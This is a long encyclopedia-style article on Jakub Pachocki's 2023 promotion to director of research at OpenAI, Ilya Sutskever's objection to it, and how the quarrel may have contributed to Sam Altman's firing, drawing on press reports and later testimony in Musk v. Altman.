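# Jakub Pachocki's promotion and Ilya Sutskever's research-leadership rift at OpenAI (2023)

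## The promotion and the events of autumn 2023

In the autumn of 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoted Jakub Pachocki to director of research. The promotion reportedly put Pachocki at the same level as Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, whom he had worked under until then. On 17 November Sutskever and three other board members fired Altman, and within a day the press reported that Sutskever had objected to a reduction of his role.

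### The people and the board

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Altman, Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded it as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, and Altman became chief executive in 2019. Sutskever came from Google, already well known as one of the three scientists behind AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that helped to start the current era of AI. Metz (2024) reports in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever's first title at OpenAI was research director, so Pachocki's new title was much the same.

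Greg Brockman, also a founder, was OpenAI's president and chaired its board. In its statement on the firing, which appears in InformationWeek's *OpenAI Board Boots CEO Sam Altman, President Quits*, the board described Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as "the leader of the company's research, product, and safety functions". By November, OpenAI had a chief scientist, a director of research and a chief technology officer who also led research. How the three divided the work is not public.

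Pachocki is a Polish computer scientist who won Google's Code Jam programming contest in 2012, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and joined OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI credits him with leading OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the five-on-five video game Dota 2, and GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023 and put into ChatGPT. He had worked on the Dota system with Brockman and another researcher, Szymon Sidor, according to The Verge's *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023). His earlier work with Brockman is relevant because press reports put Brockman on Altman's side of the quarrel with Sutskever.

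In July 2023, some months before Altman promoted Pachocki, Sutskever and the AI safety researcher Jan Leike started the Superalignment team to find ways to control future AI systems more capable than people. (OpenAI folded the team into the rest of its research in May 2024, according to a Bloomberg report in Daily Maverick (2024).) Sutskever, the chief scientist, had taken on a long-range problem, and somebody still had to direct the work on the models that OpenAI was building and selling. That may be part of why Altman promoted Pachocki, though no one involved gave that explanation in the 2023 reports.

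Sutskever worked under Altman, the chief executive, as OpenAI's chief scientist, but he also sat on the nonprofit board that supervised Altman and could dismiss him. OpenAI had kept this board in control when it created a commercial company in 2019. The company was "capped-profit", meaning that its investors could earn returns only up to a set limit, and the board owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission of making AI that benefits humanity. According to Fortune (2023), the directors could, for example, fire the chief executive if they felt that he was commercialising dangerous technology too fast. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

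The board had also shrunk from nine members at the start of the year to six by autumn. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had stepped down, as Fortune reported, and the remaining directors clashed with Altman over who should replace them. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were founders who worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur with a post at the RAND Corporation; and Helen Toner, a director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre. With only three of the six votes, they needed Sutskever to form a majority as long as Altman and Brockman stood together.

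### What the press reported about the promotion

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Altman Ouster Followed Debates Between Altman, Board* (2023), dated 17 November, was an early report of Sutskever's reduced standing. Its reporters wrote that "a month ago, Sutskever's responsibilities at the company were reduced", and attributed this to his friction with Altman and Brockman. They wrote that Sutskever then appealed to the board and won over some members, including Toner. They gave no source for these claims, although they attributed other parts of the article to a person with direct knowledge. They did not mention Pachocki. Three weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) repeated the passage almost word for word, with "in October" in place of "a month ago", so it should not count as independent confirmation.

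The promotion appears in a New York Times article of 18 November, which the Deccan Herald also carried. Two people familiar with the matter told the Times that Pachocki had risen in "recent weeks" from a position below Sutskever to one alongside him. Much nearer the top of the article, the Times reported that Sutskever objected to what he saw as his diminished role. Three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking said he worried that Altman was paying too little attention to the dangers of AI, and two of them also described his objection about his role. The reporters did not indicate whether these two were the same people who told them about Pachocki, so the total number of sources for the promotion, the objection and the safety worry is between three and five. A reader could easily infer that Sutskever was unhappy because of Pachocki's promotion, but the Times had not yet written that.

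In December, the Times published a long reconstruction, which the Star-Advertiser also ran as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. It reported that Altman gave another researcher a rank equal to Sutskever's in October, and that Sutskever felt slighted. The reporters didn't name the researcher, but the rank and the timing fit Pachocki and nobody else in the coverage. Two people with knowledge of the matter said that Sutskever told several directors he might quit, and that the board understood him to be asking it to choose between him and Altman. Sutskever's lawyer said it was "categorically false" that he had threatened to quit, but the denial, as the Times quoted it, didn't address whether he felt slighted.

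The Wall Street Journal made the connection most explicitly in *Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets*, published on 24 December 2023. Citing an unspecified number of "people familiar with the matter", the article reported that Sutskever was upset because Altman had promoted Pachocki to director of research. It also reported that Sutskever had told other directors this fitted a long-running pattern in which Altman set employees against each other or promised the same responsibilities to two executives. Sutskever's lawyer, Alex Weingarten, replied that some accounts of Sutskever's actions were inaccurate but did not identify which.

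By the end of 2023, two newspapers had linked Sutskever's anger to the promotion. Both relied on anonymous sources, some of whom may well have talked to both papers. Only Bloomberg reported that Sutskever's responsibilities had been reduced, and it did not link the reduction to Pachocki. It is reasonable to infer that the promotion and the reduction were one event, because both happened in roughly the same weeks and a chief scientist loses authority when his deputy becomes his equal, even if he keeps all his tasks. But the 2023 reports do not rule out that Altman cut Sutskever's duties in a separate decision.

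The Information, a technology news site with good sources inside OpenAI, broke the story of the resignations that followed the firing, but not that of the dispute over Pachocki's promotion. On the night of the firing, it reported that Pachocki, Sidor and Aleksander Madry, who headed a team assessing the risks of AI, had told associates they had resigned. Its reporters, Jon Victor and Amir Efrati, treated the departures as a sign of disappointment over the firing and of old divisions about safety. SiliconANGLE (2023) and The Verge both repeated the news and credited The Information, and neither mentioned a dispute about rank. Another of the site's articles from that weekend, on what preceded the firing, covered employees' arguments over whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough, which was The Information's main theme at the time.

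### When the promotion happened

No exact date is public, and OpenAI seems never to have announced the promotion. The Times settled on October. The Journal's "early fall" could mean September or October, and Bloomberg reported that Sutskever's duties had been reduced a month earlier, which would be around 17 October. The difference of two or three weeks matters because the Journal also reported that Sutskever first approached fellow directors in early October to recommend firing Altman. If Pachocki was promoted after that, Sutskever had already turned against Altman by the time of the promotion.

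OpenAI's biography of Pachocki says he "served as Director of Research spearheading the development of GPT‑4 and OpenAI Five", yet OpenAI Five dates from 2018 and 2019, and GPT-4 was on sale months before October 2023. Perhaps the company's writers listed his title and projects together without matching their dates. Or perhaps Pachocki already held some version of the title, and in the autumn Altman changed only his rank relative to Sutskever. The Times's first report described both a new title and a new rank, and its sources were specific about the rank.

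### The board's other complaints

The promotion came during several other disputes. The directors who wanted Altman out believed he was not open with them, and people familiar with their thinking gave the press several examples. In September Altman met investors in the Middle East about a project to make AI chips, and three people told the Times that the board worried he was not sharing all his plans. Some senior executives had also brought complaints about him to the board.

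In October Toner published a research paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with the caution of a rival, Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and Altman told her the paper could cause problems. He began lobbying to get her off the board and, according to several people who spoke to Bloomberg, misrepresented directors' views to one another in the process. In one conversation he reportedly said that McCauley wanted Toner gone, which McCauley called "absolutely false" when other directors asked her about it. An OpenAI spokesperson said this account differed significantly from Altman's recollection, although Bloomberg also reported that Altman later offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors.

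This dispute and the promotion date from the same few weeks, and both gave directors a reason to share their impressions of Altman. The press had little access to what the people involved wrote at the time. The first reports did not mention the Sutskever memo, a 52-page document criticising Altman that Sutskever sent to the independent directors that autumn. They also did not mention the Scott email, in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, explained the firing to colleagues on 19 November.

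### From the firing to Altman's return

On a 15-minute video call on Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors voted one by one to dismiss Altman. They kept the decision secret because they feared he would rally his allies if he heard of it.

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race when he joined a video call with Sutskever at about noon the next day and found the three independent directors there too. According to Brockman's account on X, Sutskever told Altman that he was fired. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications", made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman quit within hours, and Pachocki, Madry and Sidor quit late that night. Pachocki, whose promotion had offended Sutskever, left in protest at the firing, which Sutskever had voted for. The Times counted all three among Altman's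 allies.

On Saturday the 18th, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the firing was due to "a breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board, not malfeasance or the company's safety practices. By then, D'Angelo and McCauley had called Altman to ask for his help in steadying the company, and more than two dozen of his supporters had gathered at his house to press for his return.

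Talks on Sunday the 19th failed, and the board named Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive. Sutskever told employees that Altman would not return. Efrati reported in *Dozens of Staffers Quit OpenAI After Sutskever Says Altman Won't Return* that dozens of them announced they were leaving. Around midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote on X that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory.

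Sutskever changed sides on Monday, November 20. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on X, adding that he had never intended to harm OpenAI. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that morning in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he had also signed a letter in which employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board, including Sutskever himself, resigned. The letter had more than 500 signatures by then and soon had over 700, out of a staff of about 770.

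The two sides reached an agreement in principle late on Tuesday, 21 November, and news of Altman's return was out by the 22nd. He returned as chief executive but not as a board member. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined. Altman was formally reinstated on 29 November (Metz, 2023). In a message OpenAI published at the time, he listed research as his first priority and wrote that he would work on it with Murati. Pachocki also returned, and was still research director the following May, when OpenAI named him chief scientist in Sutskever's place.

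## Three accounts of what the quarrel was about

Neither Altman nor Sutskever explained their quarrel publicly in 2023. Much of the evidence about it comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk alleged that Altman and OpenAI took his donations for a nonprofit laboratory and then turned it into a business. The case, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, made public emails and sworn testimony that reporters did not have in 2023.

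Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, thought Sutskever was upset because Pachocki, who used to work for him, had overtaken him. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki different things. Other people who knew Sutskever put more weight on his fear that Altman was careless about the dangers of AI.

### A rivalry between two scientists

Scott sent his email to Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, and four other colleagues, including Nadella, at 7:31 on the morning of Sunday 19 November 2023, two days after the firing. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that collects company emails from public records, includes the email's opening and recipient list. Scott offered Shaw help with the timeline and "our best understanding of what was going on". He wrote that Sutskever "had been increasingly at odds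 with his boss, Sam ...".

Pachocki's promotion was one of those issues. In Scott's account, Pachocki was making the breakthroughs, so Altman put him in charge of OpenAI's main research on new models. Sutskever took this very hard. Scott thought Altman had made the right choice.

This account is believable and doesn't require anyone to have behaved badly. A younger scientist was getting results, and the chief executive gave him more authority. In most companies a senior colleague who resented that would have had to accept it or leave, but Sutskever was also one of the six directors who could dismiss the chief executive. People close to Sutskever described much the same reaction in 2023, when they told reporters that he objected to his diminished role.

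Scott also wrote about a separate strain over computing power. OpenAI had to divide its chips between researchers, who needed them to train new models, and the teams running ChatGPT and its other products. This could well have set Sutskever against Altman, who had the final say over the company's resources. It does not explain a quarrel over Pachocki, because Sutskever and Pachocki were both researchers and stood to gain if research got a larger share.

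Scott knew OpenAI well, but he was also an ally of Altman's, which bears on how far to trust his account. He testified at the trial that he had discussed the company's plans with Altman over dinner in 2018, according to GeekWire. In June 2019 he and Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, asked their board to approve a first investment of $1 billion. Hood also received the 2023 email, which Scott was sending to people who had a great deal of money at stake in Altman's company. By the end of that Sunday, Nadella had offered Altman a job.

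Scott was in a much worse position to know what OpenAI's directors were thinking. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, a New Yorker investigation based on interviews with more than a hundred people. They reported that Microsoft learned of the firing moments before it happened. "I couldn't get anything out of anybody," Nadella later said. Scott offered his "best understanding" two days after the firing, to help a communications executive make sense of events, and it was partly a guess about another man's feelings.

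Scott may never have repeated these claims under oath. GeekWire reported him discussing a different email at the trial, one from March 2018 in which he wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew about its commercial plans.

Even if Scott was right about Pachocki's results, Altman could have promoted the better candidate and still misled Sutskever about what the promotion meant. The rivalry also cannot explain the whole quarrel. Pachocki's promotion came only weeks before Altman's firing. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported Sutskever's testimony that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing.

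### Altman's conduct

Sutskever gave his own version on 1 October 2025, when lawyers in the Musk case questioned him under oath before the trial. They asked him about his 2023 memo. On its first page, he had accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against each other.

In the memo's section on Pachocki, which begins on page 21, Sutskever wrote that a single episode "involves Sam lying, undermining Mira, undermining Ilya, and pitting Jakub against Ilya". When Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked him what the lie was, Sutskever answered that Altman was telling him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run".

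Eddy then asked Sutskever whether he had perceived that as lying. Before he could reply, his lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, objected that the questioning was close to harassment and that these were "granular details of examples". Eddy protested that the question was fair but moved on to another part of the memo. The published transcript therefore contains the accusation and a one-sentence explanation of it, but not what Altman told either man.

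The explanation does fit a December 2023 Wall Street Journal report that Sutskever complained to other directors about Altman promising the same responsibilities to two executives. Farrow and Marantz read the Sutskever memo and obtained private notes by Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher who left in 2020 and co-founded its rival Anthropic. They wrote that the accusations in these documents included Altman offering the same job to two people. They did not name the two, so this could be the Pachocki episode or something from Amodei's time at OpenAI.

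Sutskever's charge about Murati makes more sense given that she also led research. If Altman was privately discussing with Pachocki how research would be run, he was bypassing both her and Sutskever. This is an inference, because Eddy did not ask about Murati's part in the episode. Eddy also did not ask about a cryptic note that follows the accusation in the memo, "Joint work with Greg and Jakub?" Brockman and Pachocki had worked closely on earlier projects, and Sutskever may have meant a newer one.

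Sutskever could testify directly to what Altman told him, but unless he was in the room for the other conversation, he relied on Pachocki or somebody else for what Altman said there. He did not name a source in his answer. Much of the rest of the memo was based on material from Murati.

Other witnesses described Altman in similar terms. Murati said in video testimony that Altman "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, Bloomberg Government reported. Toner testified that the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior, so no one single cause", which involved his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Transformer's *Book Review* judged that two 2025 books, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, together portray a leader with "a concerning habit of dishonesty, deception, and manipulation".

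All this makes it more likely that Altman gave Sutskever and Pachocki different stories. But the witnesses are not independent, because Murati gave Sutskever evidence and Toner read the memo he made from it. Altman's reputation for telling people what they want to hear also does not establish what he told Sutskever and Pachocki in the autumn of 2023.

Altman's reply to charges of this kind is also general. He told Farrow and Marantz that he attributed the criticism to having been too inclined to avoid conflict, particularly early in his career. They also reported that the directors pressed him, on a call after the firing, to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman said he did not recall the exchange but might have meant that he tries to be a unifying force. One director took the remark as an admission that he lied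 to people and would continue to do so.

Altman's explanation is consistent with most of Sutskever's account. A chief executive who dislikes conflict would naturally be tempted to reassure two eminent scientists who each expected to lead research. Each would then have a different idea of how the company was going to work, which is what Sutskever complained of. Altman and Sutskever differ over intent. Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI director, roughly sided with Altman on this, telling Farrow and Marantz that he was "not this Machiavellian villain" but someone who came to believe his own changing sales pitches.

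It is hard to say more without Altman's actual words. He may have made two promises he knew he could not keep. He may equally have changed his plans between conversations, or said something vague that each man heard as a commitment. In his memo to the directors, Sutskever called it lying, but he was the one who had lost authority, and he wanted them to dismiss Altman.

### Research direction and safety

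By autumn 2023 Sutskever was helping to lead the Superalignment team, while Pachocki, on Scott's account, was in charge of research on the main models. If Sutskever expected those models to become dangerous soon, he would have cared a great deal who directed the work on them and how fast it went.

There is good evidence that Sutskever expected this. According to Fortune (2025), Hao reported that he told his team in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match human abilities in all areas, and building one is OpenAI's long-term goal. Sutskever thought governments would want it badly enough to put the scientists who built it in danger. A former employee told Farrow and Marantz about a company meeting at which Sutskever warned that within a few years almost everyone at OpenAI would have to switch to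 safety work.

His team also had a grievance about resources. OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1 and 2 percent. Researchers there believed that the company was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Scott described the division of computing power as a contest between research and products, but in this account it was also a question of safety.

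This allows a safety reading of the promotion, in which Altman gave more authority to the scientist who was pushing the models forward and less to the one who wanted the company to prepare for what they might do. But the known evidence does not connect Sutskever's worry to Pachocki. The people who spoke to the New York Times in November 2023 described his fear about safety and his objection to his reduced role as separate complaints. When Eddy asked Sutskever about the Pachocki episode, he talked about how Altman was going to run the company, not about any danger in Pachocki's work.

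The Sutskever memo did contain a complaint about safety, but Farrow and Marantz's account of it concerns other people. As OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4 Turbo, Altman apparently told Murati that the model did not need safety approval, citing the company's general counsel, Jason Kwon. When Murati checked with Kwon, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". OpenAI told the reporters it was not a big deal.

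Some of Sutskever's testimony weakens the case that safety was his main motive. He thought Toner's October paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. One or two days after the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Anthropic had a reputation for being more cautious. Sutskever testified that the other directors were a lot more supportive of this than he was, and that he was "very unhappy about it".

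These reactions separate Sutskever from the independent directors and make it harder to describe the four people who fired Altman as a single safety faction. They do not prove that he was indifferent to risk. He had helped to found OpenAI, and he could have wanted it to be safer without wanting a competitor to run it.

There was also speculation that a technical discovery had alarmed Sutskever. *Elon Musk warns 'something scared' OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023), published eight days after the firing, reported this warning from Musk, who had helped recruit Sutskever to OpenAI. Musk had left OpenAI years before and was himself asking what had scared Sutskever, so his remark doesn't show whether Pachocki's research was involved.

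Sutskever connected safety to the quarrel through Altman's character. He told another director that Altman was not "the guy who should have his finger on the button", Farrow and Marantz reported, and he concluded in the memos that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". At the trial, he testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to a report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. He seems to have been arguing that a company cannot handle a dangerous technology if its leaders can't rely on what the chief executive tells them. He was already making this argument in 2023, so he did not invent it for the court.

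### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

On that argument, the Pachocki episode could matter for safety even if Pachocki's research was safe. Conflicting instructions to the two people directing research would be a bad sign in any laboratory that expected to build something dangerous. The accounts based on conduct and on safety are therefore largely compatible, and Sutskever may have seen them as the same complaint.

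Hurt pride is compatible with both other accounts. Sutskever could have been jealous of Pachocki and also right that Altman had misled him, and the jealousy would have given him a reason to pay attention. His testimony about an older dispute suggests that the two motives could be closely mixed. In the memo, under the heading "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", he complained about a time when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. This complaint about evasiveness closely resembles the one about Pachocki. But he added that the conditions were unfair, as far as he knew them, and that Altman should have rejected them outright, so a straight answer in Amodei's favour would presumably not have satisfied him.

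The same may be true of Pachocki's promotion. If Altman had told both men plainly that Pachocki would now lead the main research, Sutskever would have had no lie to report. Scott's account implies that Sutskever would have been just as upset, whereas Sutskever's own account implies that he would have lost his main objection, at least to this episode.

Scott and Sutskever also disagree about what Altman did. Scott described a clear decision, in which Altman saw who was making progress and put him in charge. In Sutskever's account, Altman left the decision unclear by telling Sutskever and Pachocki different things about how the company would work. Both could be true if Altman gave the conflicting assurances first and decided afterwards, or if he decided and then softened the news for Sutskever. The reports of the new arrangement don't settle this, since Scott wrote that Pachocki was in charge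 of the main model research, while the Times's sources put him level with Sutskever. If Altman told Pachocki he was in charge and told Sutskever they were equals, the two could easily have had different ideas about who had the last word.

Only Pachocki and Altman would know what Altman told Pachocki, and Pachocki does not appear to have commented publicly on the episode. The closest he came was resigning on the night Altman was fired. Sutskever had written that Altman was pitting Pachocki against him, which would make Pachocki a victim of the same behaviour, but Pachocki evidently did not consider this a reason to remove Altman, who had also just promoted him.

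## Whether the promotion helped cause the firing

Altman's promotion of Pachocki could have contributed to the firing in several ways. It could have given Sutskever his reason for wanting Altman gone, or pushed him to act that autumn on reasons he already had. It could also have helped persuade D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, whose votes he needed. The evidence is much stronger for some of these possibilities than for others.

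### Sutskever's motive

According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, asked Sutskever how long he had been planning to propose Altman's removal. He replied that "planning" was the wrong word because removal had not been feasible. She then asked how long he had been considering it, and he answered, "At least a year." If that is right, he was considering it by November 2022, a year before the firing and about eleven months before the promotion, so the promotion cannot have been his original reason.

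He said the same at the trial on 11 May 2026, and confirmed that he had talked with Murati "for a long time" about removing Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The year of gathering proof is hard to reconcile with his deposition, in which he described collecting screenshots only after the independent directors asked for them. It seems more likely that he thought about removing Altman for a year, then collected evidence for a few weeks.

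Sutskever was recalling events from two years earlier and could not remember a lot about them, including exactly who had asked him for the memo. He also had a personal reason to favour this answer, since a long-held worry about a chief executive's honesty sounds better than resentment of a younger colleague. But the answer was not entirely flattering, because it meant he had worked beside Altman for a year while hoping for a chance to remove him. He had little financial reason to exaggerate. He told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and he had testified earlier that the company was probably paying his legal fees.

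Sutskever also had doubts about Altman's candour long before Pachocki was a rival. In 2017, when OpenAI's founders were arguing over who should run the company, he wrote to Altman, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman. "Your stated reasons have changed," he wrote. Sutskever then worked with Altman for another six years, so the email hardly proves that he wanted Altman dismissed.

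The promotion probably still strengthened Sutskever's existing wish to remove Altman. People often put up with a boss they distrust until something happens to them personally. Before October, Sutskever could doubt Altman and still be the most senior person in research. Afterwards he had less influence to counter Altman's, and a new example of the behaviour he disliked. The New York Times reported that he told directors he might quit, which would fit this explanation, but his lawyer denied the report. It is hard to say how much the promotion added to his motive. In the published parts of the deposition, nobody asked Sutskever how he felt about Pachocki's new rank.

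### Why he acted that autumn

Sutskever's explanation of the timing does not involve Pachocki. Eddy read him a sentence from a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey, which said he had been waiting for a moment when "the board dynamics" would allow Altman to be replaced, and Sutskever confirmed it. He testified that he had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", and that this came about through "a sequence of rapid departures".

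The vote count supports him. Sutskever and the three independent directors had four of the board's nine votes, one short of a majority, until the board shrank to six members in 2023 and their four votes became enough.

That explains why he had not acted earlier, but not why he acted in October, some time after the last of the departures. He barely dealt with the directors he needed outside board meetings. He testified that he had interacted with Toner "not too frequently" in 2023 before he spoke to her about Altman's management, and that he did not see much of McCauley either. The promotion is an obvious candidate for what made him approach them. Bloomberg's December 2023 account placed the reduction of his responsibilities before his appeal to the board.

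The Wall Street Journal reported that Sutskever was already recommending Altman's dismissal in early October, perhaps before the promotion, which makes it harder to argue that the promotion helped cause the firing. But the conflicting assurances Sutskever described were about how the company "would be run", which sounds like a discussion of plans. If so, he could have known about the promotion, and resented it, some weeks before Pachocki had the title.

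Altman's attempt to remove Toner from the board, also in October, is a rival explanation. If he had succeeded and filled her seat with an ally, the board would have been split three to three, and Sutskever would have lost his majority. That would have given him and the independent directors a good reason to hurry.

Sutskever's behaviour complicates that explanation, because he had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and at one point supported it. Someone determined to dismiss Altman would not normally help him remove a director who might vote for the dismissal. Sutskever may have been hiding his intentions, or he may not yet have decided to act when the argument over Toner's paper began. If he had not yet decided, something later in October must have changed his mind, and Pachocki's rise could have been part of it. Eddy did not ask him to explain.

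Of the three claims, the one about timing seems to best support the view that the promotion mattered. It requires only that the promotion turned an existing wish to fire Altman into a decision once the board had become small enough. But it depends on the order of events within a few weeks, which the sources disagree about, and neither Sutskever nor any of the directors has publicly given this explanation.

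### The memo and its evidence

Sutskever's memo came fairly late in the process. Before the independent directors read it, he had talked to them about Altman, and they had told him they were concerned and asked for supporting material. He thought the request had "most likely" come from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots, though it could have come from all three directors together.

By then Sutskever had decided that Altman should be fired. When Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, asked him what action he had thought appropriate, he replied, "Termination." He sent the memo to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

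The deposition transcript gives a rough idea of how much of the memo concerned Pachocki. The lawyers referred to its pages by the numbers stamped on them as evidence. Eddy called page 529 the second page, so the memo starts at 528 and, at 52 pages, ends at 579. The Pachocki episode begins at 548. A section headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" appears at 564. The episode can therefore fill about 16 pages at most:

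564 − 548 = 16, and 16 ÷ 52 ≈ 31 percent.

This is an upper limit, because other sections may lie between 548 and 564, and the episode might take up only a page or two. Even at its longest, it would leave more than two-thirds of the memo for other complaints. The retaliation section and whatever follows it also fill 16 pages, from 564 to 579, so Sutskever may have given Murati's treatment as much space as his own dispute with Pachocki.

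Length is a poor guide to importance because screenshots take up a lot of room. Sutskever meant the Pachocki episode to illustrate all three charges on the memo's first page, and a short example like that could have impressed the directors more than many pages of messages. They could also have already made up their minds and skimmed it. The page count shows that Sutskever's case was much broader than the promotion, but not which part of it persuaded any director to vote for the firing.

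Much of that case was second-hand. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. His source was Murati, who had heard it from a colleague, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not check with Lightcap. He also wrote, again on Murati's word, that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and he did not ask Brockman about it. "It didn't occur to me," he testified. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me."

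No one else seems to have checked it either. In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to several colleagues, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether they had and recalled no discussion of it. When Eddy asked about Altman's position on the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, Sutskever conceded that he had only thought he knew it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He did not withdraw his accusations, and he told her that he had learned no new facts that changed his view.

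His reliance on Murati matters more because her account is disputed. Field wrote in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati had "receipts" but that they "mostly confuse her own story". Murati has stood by what she told the board.

Sutskever was a better witness to the Pachocki episode than to most of the other matters Eddy raised, because he knew first-hand what Altman had told him, though not what Altman had told Pachocki. He was also less neutral about it. A careful director would have wanted to hear from Pachocki before relying on the story, but there is no sign that any of the directors spoke to him about it.

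No complete copy of the memo appears to be public. It was an exhibit at the deposition, where the lawyers read passages aloud, and reporters who have seen it have quoted other passages. Sutskever also sent the board a separate memo criticising Brockman, which could be relevant too, given his cryptic note about "joint work with Greg and Jakub". Musk's lawyers did not have that memo by the day of the deposition, and they ended the session arguing with Sutskever's lawyer over whether they had ever asked for it.

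### What moved the other directors

Toner has given the fullest account of the independent directors' thinking. In video testimony played at the trial, she said that a starting point for the decision was when Sutskever confided some of his concerns to her (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Her statement that there was "no one single cause" is evidence against treating the promotion as the explanation for the firing, but a director looking for a pattern could well have counted it as one example among many.

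But most of the examples that the directors and the press have given are about other things, and several are older. Toner said in a May 2024 interview that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists further complaints. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He did not tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. They were also surprised to find that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

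These complaints were about what Altman told the board itself, as was the dispute over Toner's seat, in which he reportedly misrepresented directors to one another. The directors could check that story by comparing notes, but they depended on Sutskever for the Pachocki episode. In both stories, though, Altman had allegedly told different people different things. Directors who believed they had just caught him doing this to them would have found it easier to believe Sutskever.

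When Altman offered to apologise for misrepresenting directors' views, they worried that people would take that incident as the sole reason for the firing, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg. They thought the problems went deeper. If they did not want even the dispute over Toner to count as the cause, they probably would not have accepted a disagreement over a researcher's rank as the cause.

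The promotion's most likely influence on these directors was through Sutskever. They had several reasons to distrust Altman that did not depend on Pachocki, but their three votes out of six were not enough to dismiss Altman. If the promotion helped bring Sutskever to them that October, it helped supply the fourth vote, whether or not they cared about his rank.

### The outside review and the trial

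In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing, and OpenAI published a summary the following March. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including one with Sutskever, according to his later testimony. The investigators concluded that the firing resulted from "a breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman, not from safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but in a hurry and "without a full inquiry", and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever has agreed that the board rushed, which he blamed on its inexperience.

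Bret Taylor, the new chair, described the breakdown slightly more broadly, as one between the board and both Altman and Brockman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). Neither Taylor's remarks nor OpenAI's summary mentioned the promotion. The closest reference is a finding that the old board had hoped to ease "internal management challenges". That phrase might cover the quarrel over Pachocki, but it would fit Murati's complaints equally well.

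The summary is weak evidence about a detail like this. People involved in the review later told reporters that WilmerHale delivered its findings orally and never wrote a full report. OpenAI had already reinstated Altman, and its board was deciding whether he should stay. The investigators could have questioned Sutskever at length about Pachocki without the public learning of it.

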